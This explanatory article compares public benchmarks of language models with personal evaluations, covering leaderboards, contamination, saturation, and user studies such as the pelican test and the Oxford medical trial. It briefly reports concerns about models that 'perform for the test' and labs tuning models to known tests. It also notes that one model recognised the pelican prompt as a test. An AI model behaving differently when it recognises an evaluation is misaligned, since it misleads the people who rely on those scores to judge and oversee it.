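# Personal evaluations of AI models and how they complement public benchmarks

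## What public benchmarks and personal evaluations measure

People use the same language model to draft letters, fix software and look up facts, and no single measurement covers all of these uses. One way to compare models is a public benchmark, a fixed, published set of tasks with a standard scoring rule that evaluators use to compare many models. Another is a personal evaluation, a test that a user designs around their own tasks and judges by their own standards. For example, a programmer might keep a folder of bugs that last year's model couldn't fix and give them to each new model, or someone might put the same riddle to every new chatbot.

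Benchmarks are much older than language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the best AI methods did no better than simple statistics on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and this result helped bring on a long slump in AI research. ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, helped end the slump in 2012. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other image sets too, although their percentage scores did not carry over. People now trust rankings of language models in the same way, but Hardt thinks they have less reason to.

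### From questions to a leaderboard

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is a simple example of the procedure. As Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, describes it, the evaluator pastes each question and its four possible answers into a template, which typically tells the model to end with a line such as "Answer: C". A script finds the letter and checks it against the key. The score is the share of questions the model got right, usually averaged over 8 to 32 runs. Small details still differ between evaluators, and four popular code libraries use four different templates. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings on one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance could explain that spread on so short a test.

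Other tasks are scored differently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes 500 problems taken from issues filed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and the evaluator runs tests on the result. Evaluators often grade open-ended answers with a second language model, called an LLM judge, and the choice of judge can change the score.

A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Many leaderboards fold several benchmarks into one number. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations. Here they are, with the model that led each one when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index's fifth version in late October:

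| Evaluation | What the model does | Items | Weight | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 91 | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automates workflows in business software | 657 | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions from long documents | 100 | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 132 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
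| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out tasks at a command line | 66 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Runs scientific workflows at a command line | 70 | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts without inventing any | 3,000 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

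Claude Opus 5.5 came top overall with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. That order depends on how the firm weighted the tests. Opus was four points ahead on FrontierCode and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the firm had moved FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would have gained 1.2 points on Opus, about enough to swap first and second place. Settings matter even more. At low effort, which costs a tenth as much, Opus 5.5 scores 35, below Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. Hardt also notes that merging many tests into one ranking resembles counting votes in an election, and that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the strong ones.

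### Four terms for reading a score

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks conducted with a team of 29 experts, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest without calculators. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence about problems with large numbers. The paper splits each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. Each step can leave out part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 81% relied at least partly on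 exact matching, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Exact matching works for sums but cannot measure whether a reader would find an explanation clear.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". Evaluators can seldom rule out contamination, because developers train models on huge collections of web text whose contents outsiders do not know. Hardt writes that a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor and later found that frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%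 in eight months. The percentage alone does not show whether the rise came from better programming or growing familiarity with the test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore calls for every leaderboard to have an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. GPQA-Diamond reached that point, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index in September. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce). A value near 1 means that the gap is too small to distinguish from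 chance. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.6 standard errors. This count depends on how the formula treats test size. It counts a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, so that a few giant benchmarks do not dominate. With the full test sizes, more than 80% of the benchmarks land in a different category, although their order stays much the same. Saturation is not always a fault, because sometimes the models have mastered the task.

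The harness is the software around a model (instructions, tools, memory, settings) that affects how well it performs. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward only its own notes. The same model scored 98.6% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers often publish coding scores with very little about the harness, prompts or tools, so readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable. An ordinary chat app uses yet another harness, so its users may get noticeably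 different results from those on the leaderboard.

### Forms of personal evaluation

Personal evaluations range from trying one favourite prompt to running something close to a private benchmark. *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* (Mehta, 2026) describes how the same five demonstrations filled social media within an hour of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including a version of the game Minecraft made from a single prompt.

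A user who tries several prompts and judges the answers by eye is running vibe tests. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice by how users tailor both what they ask and what counts as a good answer. In one of its examples, a tester asks two models to explain a concept through cooking to a non-technical audience, then compares the replies for clarity and a familiar tone. Another tester who cares more about brevity could prefer the other model's reply to the same prompt, and neither tester would be mistaken.

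A scripted private suite takes more work, because the user has to write checks that a program can run. The researcher Nicholas Carlini built nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with models, and most of them run the code that the model writes and check what it does. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer ezyang describes building on Carlini's framework and adding a task only when a leading model has failed it. One task was to adapt a tool that turns terminal recordings into animated images so that it would output plain text instead. ezyang added it because the model did not quite reproduce the original timing of the frames.

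Some users take the more laborious approach of analysing their own work logs. ezyang proposes replaying a saved transcript up to the point where a model went wrong, such as by repeatedly adding code that hides errors, and checking whether a new instruction fixes the problem. This was still mostly a plan when ezyang described it. YourBench, from the AI platform Hugging Face, automates part of the work by generating test questions from a user's documents. McConnon reports in *AI's new benchmark rule* that YourBench reproduced the ranking of models on seven parts of MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark, for under $15. In the same article, Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, warned that success on MMLU does not mean the tool will do well on whatever documents a user has.

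### What each kind of test gives up

Public benchmarks give every model the same items and score them under one rule, so outsiders can compare the results and sometimes find mistakes. They also usually have the advantage of more items. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 questions. But three of the nine parts of the Intelligence Index each have 70 tasks or fewer, which is fewer than Carlini put together alone, although the firm that runs the index repeats each of those tasks three to five times.

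Public benchmarks can miss much of what users want from a model. ezyang found that the coding benchmarks Google chose for the launch of one Gemini model covered contest problems, teaching exercises and bug fixes, which are a small part of what programmers want. Model developers also know which benchmarks buyers look at, and can optimise for them. The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers secret, and Artificial Analysis raised the weight of such tests in its index from 40% in September to 60% in October. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks as prone to saturation as public ones, but they studied only four private ones, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Still, their explanation is plausible, since developers can learn what kind of questions a benchmark contains without seeing them.

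The items in a personal evaluation come from the user's own work, so they are relevant to that user, and no developer has tuned a model to them. The second advantage lasts only while the user keeps the items private. Once thousands of people post the Minecraft prompt, it becomes a public benchmark with one item and no scoring rule. Even so, ezyang wants users to publish their suites so that developers learn where their models fall short.

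Personal evaluations lack the advantages of scale and outside scrutiny. With few items, luck strongly affects the result. The user is the only judge, so nobody else can notice a broken test or a score affected by a bad mood. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, warns that people who have not set their criteria beforehand will adjust their expectations to fit the results. Even a careful method can introduce bias. If every task in a suite was chosen because one particular model failed it, that model starts at zero and almost any other model will look like an improvement.

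### Three questions that people run together

The best model for a particular user depends on that user's tasks, taste, budget and software. A personal evaluation addresses these directly. A benchmark helps to the extent that its tasks resemble the user's, and benchmark scores sometimes differ from results in use.

Determining which model is most capable overall requires a broad sample of tasks. No individual's work supplies one, and whether any benchmark does is disputed. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world, because any finite collection is specific and reflects someone's choices about what to include. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to calling them "general". On the Intelligence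 Index, the most capable model is the one with the highest weighted average across nine tests, using weights chosen by Artificial Analysis. These tests still cover a far wider range of tasks than one person's prompts.

"Which model is safe?" is a different question again, because it concerns what a model does rarely, or for people with bad intentions, or to people other than its user. A month of ordinary use reveals little about any of this, and neither does a high capability score. Safety benchmarks exist, but Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks for alignment (whether models behave as people intend) often target notions such as "harmlessness" that have no agreed definition. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that the benchmarks used in AI oversight also fail to capture how models "perform for the test". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca,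 2025), a review of about 100 studies, reports that regulators increasingly rely on benchmark scores, and that the recurring faults of benchmarks include gaming and weak construct validity.

The first two questions can have different answers, as a hypothetical example shows. A translator who turns Portuguese contracts into English is choosing between models A and B. On a composite leaderboard, A scores 58 and B scores 50. She takes 20 clauses from old jobs and decides in advance that a good translation should keep the legal meaning, translate each defined term consistently, and need little rewriting. Both models translate the clauses, and a colleague removes the models' names so that the comparison is blind. She prefers B's version for 14 of the 20 clauses. A writes smoother English but varies the defined terms, which can change the meaning of a contract.

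B is the better model for her, at least until a larger sample overturns the result. Judging by the leaderboard, A is still more capable overall, and her results on 20 clauses don't contradict that. An index like the one from Artificial Analysis is primarily in English, with multilingual performance measured separately, so it didn't cover her kind of work. If a friend who writes software asks her which model to buy, she should refer him to the leaderboard or suggest that he try both on some of his own bugs.

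## How users test models: surveys, collected reports and published test suites

Most people who try a new model on their own work leave no record of it, so the evidence about how they test comes from one small survey, one collection of public reviews, and a few users who have published their tests. Itzhak and colleagues produced the survey and the collection to learn what vibe-testing consists of before they automated it for an experiment.

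### A survey of 51 technical users

The 51 unpaid volunteers answered posts on X, Reddit and similar sites. Twenty-four described themselves as AI or machine-learning experts, 24 as technical, and three as "somewhat technical". Forty-seven used AI tools every day, and 88% named coding among their main uses.

Before the first question, participants read a definition of vibe-testing that covered any informal judgement of a model through one's own prompts, whether on purpose or not. 82% then said that they had vibe-tested a model, 14% weren't sure and 4% said no. With a definition that wide, it's hard to see how a daily user could answer no, so the 82% says little about deliberate testing. The questions about habits are more informative. These were the most common answers, as shares of the people who answered each question:

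| What they do when testing | Share | What matters most in an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try tasks from their own work | 73% | Correctness | 92% |
| Compare the outputs of different models | 65% | Clarity and structure | 59% |
| Check tone, style or personality | 49% | Fit with their workflow | 41% |
| Give deliberately vague instructions | 45% | Tone and style | 33% |
| Use a small set of personal test prompts | 39% | Consistency | 20% |
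| Run the same prompt again | 39% | Handling of ambiguity | 18% |

Most of this testing is improvised. About half of the respondents make up their prompts each time, 35% reuse some of them, and only 10% (five people) keep a consistent set. In answer to a separate question, 18% said they had a "golden prompt", a single test that they always run. Someone who improvises can still compare two models side by side, but has no fixed prompts to run on the next release.

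In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents said that at least one model they had encountered felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. Asked how closely their impressions match published results on a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6, and fewer than a quarter chose anything below 4. The typical respondent seems to find benchmark scores roughly right and to remember the exceptions. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61% picked fit with their workflow, 41% picked style, and 27% picked trustworthiness or safety.

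The paper also reports that 83% were interested in a tool to structure or automate their testing, counting both the 33% who answered "yes" and the 51% who answered "maybe".

These percentages can't be generalized to all AI users. People who respond to a call for a study titled "Vibe-Testing AI Systems" probably enjoy testing models, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias. The survey also has almost no data on people without a technical background. The sample is so small that, even if it had been random, the 41% for workflow fit would be compatible with about 27% to 55% in the wider population. The answers are also self-reported, and a person who puts correctness first on a form may still prefer the friendlier of two answers in practice. The survey doesn't show whether anyone's tests led them to the right model.

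### Forty public comparisons

For the second source, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. They searched for model names together with terms like "vs", "review", "feels" and "I prefer". They included a report if it named a specific model, described at least one concrete test and gave a subjective judgement. They left out advertising and reports that discussed only benchmark scores.

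The researchers then used two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had picked by vibe-testing, to extract each passage from the reports in which someone judged a model on a particular task. They checked the passages, removed false positives and corrected errors. The two models then proposed groups of similar criteria, so that "answer clarity" and "clear output" would both count as clarity, while the researchers drew up their own lists. After merging the lists, the researchers settled on a final set of labels and had every passage labelled again, with instructions to quote the exact words that supported each label and to omit doubtful labels.

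The result is a list with two halves. Seven input dimensions describe what users test:

- the type of task
- its complexity
- whether it has a real-world setting
- the role or audience that the prompt specifies
- how much the prompt leaves unsaid
- how tight its constraints are
- whether it comes with reference material

Eleven output dimensions describe how users compare and judge answers. Seven of them resemble the survey's categories: correctness, clarity, tone, workflow fit, reliability, trustworthiness and the handling of ambiguity. The other four are the setup of the comparison, cognitive load (how tiring the answer is to follow), friction (how much the model resists what the user wants) and anthropomorphism (how human it feels).

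Since a report had to contain a subjective judgement to be included, the collection can't show how often people judge models subjectively. Itzhak and colleagues say that they chose the reports for variety and concreteness, and that the labelling is subjective. The list is still useful for sorting out disagreements. Suppose one programmer pastes in a failing function and demands only code, while another describes the same bug in a sentence and asks for an explanation. If they disagree about which model is better, the reason may simply be that they ran different tests. If they used the same prompt and still disagree, the cause is more likely to be a difference in what they value, or luck.

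### Turning past conversations into tests

A scripted suite replaces improvised questions with fixed tests. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) describes tests that Carlini drew from his own conversations. They mostly cover three kinds of request: starting a new program from a description, changing existing code, and finding answers that are hard to look up because there are no good search terms for them. When a request depended too much on its context to check automatically, he wrote a new question that kept the core of the request.

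One of the tests goes back to an idea he had for a contest in deliberately obscure C code, for which he needed a short program that writes an image file. It works like this:

1. The script sends the model the prompt "Draw an american flag to stdout as a .bmp", which means that the program should output the flag as a bitmap image.
2. The model may surround its code with chat, so a function extracts the first block of code from the reply.
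3. The script compiles and runs that code inside a Docker container, which separates it from the rest of the computer.
4. A model that can read images receives the resulting picture and the question "What flag is shown in this image?"
5. The test passes if the reply contains "United States" or "USA", and fails otherwise.

The whole test takes only a few lines, because Carlini designed a small language in which the operator ">>" means "and then do". Willison explains in his note on the suite, *yet-another-applied-llm-benchmark*, that the language is Python with that operator redefined, so anyone who knows Python can add tests.

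The flag test usefully fails any model whose code crashes or writes a broken image, no matter how well the model explains itself. But the last step is crude. A flag with forty stars would probably pass, and a perfect flag would fail if the image model replied only "the American flag". In another test in the suite, the model must set up a code repository using up to four commands, and the script runs each command and feeds back the output. In another, mostly for fun, the model turns ten film titles into emoji and then has to recover the titles from its own emoji.

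Carlini calls the suite "a benchmark for me", partly because of its tasks and partly because of how he runs and judges them. He types his questions plainly, without the prompting tricks that evaluators use to get the best out of a model. He also doesn't care whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it, as long as he gets the answer. An academic evaluator would call the memorised case contamination. Carlini's approach is sensible for someone choosing a tool, but if a model has memorised the flag program, its pass is weaker evidence of how it will do on the next image format he needs. He says that the suite doesn't measure general capability and that he doesn't want people to use it in serious academic work.

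His results are now mainly of historical interest. In February 2024, several models could work out that a scrambled piece of JavaScript computed the first 20 prime numbers, but none recognised a file in uuencode, an old way of writing binary data as text.

ezyang, who adopted this framework in 2025, turns failures into tests during ordinary work. After a failed task he already has a wrong answer and some way of telling that it's wrong, and he makes the second into an automatic check. He then looks for any prompt or setting that makes the task pass, which helps him find mistakes in the check itself. With his terminal-recording task, it was enough to explain how the original tool grouped its frames. He left the explanation out of the final test because he thought a model shouldn't need it. If models start to pass anyway, he can make the task harder by withholding the original tool's source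 code.

He started testing because he wanted to know whether changes to his own prompts had any effect. No leaderboard can measure that, since nobody else uses his prompts.

A suite of single prompts left out most of ezyang's work, which consisted of changes to existing projects. To test such work, a user can record the exact version of the code at the moment of a request, then restore it later and give the same request to a new model. This is a fair test, but the user also has to recreate the code's software environment. Replaying a saved transcript takes less effort, but the transcript contains one model's earlier decisions, and a different model might never have reached the same situation. ezyang therefore expects transcripts to work best for comparing instructions given to the same model.

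### A pelican on a bicycle

In one of the best-known personal evaluations, the software developer Simon Willison gives each new model the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and looks at the picture rather than using a scoring script. SVG is an image format written as text, so even a model that only produces text can draw with it. In a 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison said he had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and was increasingly dissatisfied with leaderboards. He picked the subject because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and because he saw "zero chance" that a lab would train a model for something so ridiculous, according to *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026).

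Willison meant his pelican test as a joke, but to his surprise it seemed to work. The first pelicans, from October 2024, were junk, and the more useful models mostly drew better ones. On 16 April 2026, Alibaba and Anthropic both released new models. Willison reported that day that a 21-gigabyte version of Alibaba's model, running on his own computer, had drawn a good bicycle, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had got the frame wrong twice. He very much doubted that the small model was more useful, and concluded that even the loose connection between the quality of a model's pelicans and its usefulness no longer held.

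The connection may never have been as strong as it looked, because models improved at nearly everything between 2024 and 2026, and almost any task that newer models do better would have tracked their general quality. A buyer needs a test that separates models released at about the same time, and the pelican test was already less reliable for that by November 2025. Of the five leading models that month, Willison thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican, but he also thought most practitioners would agree that Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model for the next couple of months. By May 2026 he said that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

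Readers regularly ask Willison whether the labs train for his pelican test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), he answered that they would get caught, because he would try any suspiciously good model on other animals and vehicles. He also quoted a denial by an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin. When the Alibaba result made him a little suspicious, he used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and Alibaba's model won again. This counts against narrow training on pelicans, but it doesn't rule out that the lab worked on vector drawings in general. Google has paid attention to the test. In February 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, posted an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing and a turtle on a skateboard.

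Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran the same kind of check on a larger scale. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and ran each prompt three times on each of seven models from different labs, which produced 1,008 drawings for about $80. An LLM judge rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations.

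Pelicans may just be hard to draw, so Castillo also fitted a regression that accounted for the difficulty of each combination and estimated whether any lab did unusually well on the famous pelican on a bicycle. The largest boost was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, and no lab's boost was larger than chance could explain. One of his 21 estimates, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles, was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 21.

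This is decent evidence against blatant cheating, but it doesn't rule out subtler kinds. The margins of error average about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, which could hide a real boost, and every score depends on a single judge that Castillo didn't check closely. His regression also compares each lab with the average lab, so if all seven had trained on pelicans equally, it would count the effect as part of the drawing's difficulty. The low raw rankings make that unlikely but not impossible. Castillo acknowledges that the experiment also can't detect a lab that has improved its vector drawings in general. Willison, who had only made spot checks, praised the study in a post of the same name (2026) and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific".

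Willison still runs the test, and his posts tagged *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* show what he now learns from it. He usually asks for one drawing at each of a model's effort levels and often notes the time and the price. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 took seven seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent at low effort, and took five minutes and cost 3.4 cents at maximum effort. A week earlier, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort had used its entire limit of 128,000 tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge) and cost $1.28 without producing a drawing, a failure that would matter to a buyer regardless of how well the model draws pelicans.

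Haiku's written reasoning at maximum effort began "This is the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test". In response, Willison tried a prompt for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars. He has since published that prompt too.

### Interviewing a model for a job

Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, also tests image and video models by asking for an otter on a plane. He has dozens of other favourite prompts, including one for the control panel of a starship. Another is a writing exercise about a parent who is holding a newborn and has only 47 words left to speak in their life. It tests both style and counting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost track of the number. In the newsletter's November 2025 article *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, he argues that such tests can be enough for an individual but not for an organisation, where a slightly worse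 model may affect thousands of decisions. In an earlier remark, which Willison reposted in December 2024, Mollick suggested judging how seriously a firm takes AI by whether it has people who immediately run new models through its internal benchmarks.

Mollick instead suggests treating the choice of a model like hiring. The organisation writes realistic tasks from its own work, runs each one several times on every candidate, and has experts compare the results. He bases this on OpenAI's GDPval study, in which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote projects that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other professionals completed the projects, and a third group graded the results without knowing who or what had produced them. The grading took more than an hour per question.

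Mollick also wants organisations to test models' judgement on questions that have no right answer. To show how, he gave several models a short pitch for a company that delivers guacamole by drone and asked each one ten times to rate its viability from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but ratings differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea very highly, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings, and all of them rated it higher than Mollick, who would have given it a 2 at most.

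The ten repetitions show that the differences between models weren't just luck, but not why the models differ. One pitch isn't enough to tell whether Grok is generous to business ideas in general or only to this one. A company that wanted to know would need to try a few dozen pitches, including some whose outcome it already knows.

A firm that can't spare its experts could instead use YourBench, the Hugging Face tool, to generate questions from its documents. Its developers tested it on parts of MMLU, where they could compare its questions with human-written ones. A firm usually has no such questions for its own manuals, so someone who knows the material should at least read a sample of the generated ones. Questions about a manual also won't show whether a model can write a usable report from it, a task closer to what Mollick has in mind.

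### Repetition, secrecy and cost

| Method | Source of tasks | Grading | Repetition | Secrecy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's suite | His past conversations | Mostly by running the code | Same tests for each new model | Published | Writing the checks |
| ezyang's suite | Tasks that a leading model failed | By running the code | After any change of model or prompt | Meant for publication | Writing the checks, plus a few dollars per run |
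| Willison's pelican | One invented prompt | By eye | Usually one drawing per effort level | Main prompt public, some backups secret | Usually cents per drawing |
| Mollick's interview | The organisation's own work | By experts | Several runs per task | Internal | Experts' time |

Carlini and ezyang gave up secrecy so that other people could use, check and extend their tests. Willison's backups are a compromise that anyone can easily copy. A user can publish a favourite test and keep a few similar ones private. If a new model does far better on the public test than on the private ones, the public result is suspect. The supply of backups eventually runs out, because showing a result usually means showing the prompt.

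How many times a user can repeat a test depends largely on how the answers are graded. Castillo paid about eight cents per drawing, including the judge, so he could make a thousand of them. If an organisation tests five models on 20 tasks, three times each, and has an expert read all 300 answers, the grading would take one person about two months at an hour per answer. The organisation would have to repeat this when the next models came out, which Mollick expects to happen several times a year.

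## Benchmark scores compared with results in use

An organisation that can't spare two months of an expert's time to test models would like to know whether a published score would have led it to the same choice. Several research groups have tested the same models both on a benchmark and with people who used the models or judged their work. The percentages often differ widely. It is harder to establish whether the models' ranking also changes, which matters more when choosing one.

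### Medical decisions with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them at home, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

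When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

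The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases during the conversations, roughly a quarter less often than when they had the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

Even more often, the model supplied a correct answer and the user left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users were poor at picking out the correct ones, and only 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were right. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in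 a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these failures. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, and in several cases models scored above 80% where users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers then had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their results on a scenario didn't help predict how often real people would name a relevant condition for it.

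The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge alone could hardly have helped with naming conditions, since the models already did that 95% of the time when they had the facts, but a model that asked better questions might have helped.

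### Benchmark questions as conversations

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made the same comparison using 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, an ordinary general-knowledge benchmark. In their main study, 650 online workers answered some of these questions with the help of a chatbot and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The chatbot was GPT-4o for some participants and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b for others.

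The researchers tested each model alone in more than one way. When the model could reply only with the letter of an answer, as on many leaderboards, its accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people using it. When the model could answer in its own words, as chatbots do, the average difference fell to 10 points, so the letter-only format accounted for about half of the original difference.

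GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate when the models answered in free text on their own, but its lead was nine points among people who went straight to the chatbot and five among people who had first tried the question themselves. Someone who paid extra for GPT-4o because of the 25-point lead would have gained less accuracy than they expected.

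Only about 34% of the conversations followed the pattern of a benchmark, in which the user enters the question almost word for word and submits the model's answer. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the conversations. Chang and colleagues looked more closely at over 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of them. In 69%, the user's first real prompt did not closely restate the question, and often it asked a related question that left out something essential.

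Users working with Llama, the weaker model, did better than the model alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, users did better than the model alone on only 15%.

Unlike in the medical trial, the chatbots clearly helped. Participants who had first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers with a chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. One likely reason is that Chang and colleagues compared chatbot users with people who had no help, whereas the control group in Oxford could search the web.

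### Code that passes the tests

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's change to a program counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the program. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compares the two standards in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change.

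Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided every model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this correction, the models' approval rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, compared with 35 points before it, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

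Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models, so a buyer who cares about tidy code could reasonably prefer a model with a slightly lower test score.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor can revise a change after the first review. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse. The models' approval rates seemed to be rising more slowly than their test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

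### Why the results differ

One cause is the mix of tasks. The human-written fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, while the average in an earlier METR study of the same question was over 500 lines. A model could handle nearly all of the small fixes but few of the larger projects, and its score on the small fixes wouldn't reveal this. Scores on different kinds of work can also be only weakly related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, though few models had scores on both.

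The medical trial and ChatBench both show that the user's part in the exchange is another cause. The person who writes a benchmark question knows the answer and includes everything needed to reach it. Many personal evaluations have the same flaw. A doctor who tests a chatbot on a case she has already diagnosed will mention the symptoms that matter, but her patients may not. To find out how a model will serve her patients, she would have to let some of them type the questions. Someone testing a model for their own use could collect questions before knowing the answers and keep the original wording, without adding missing details.

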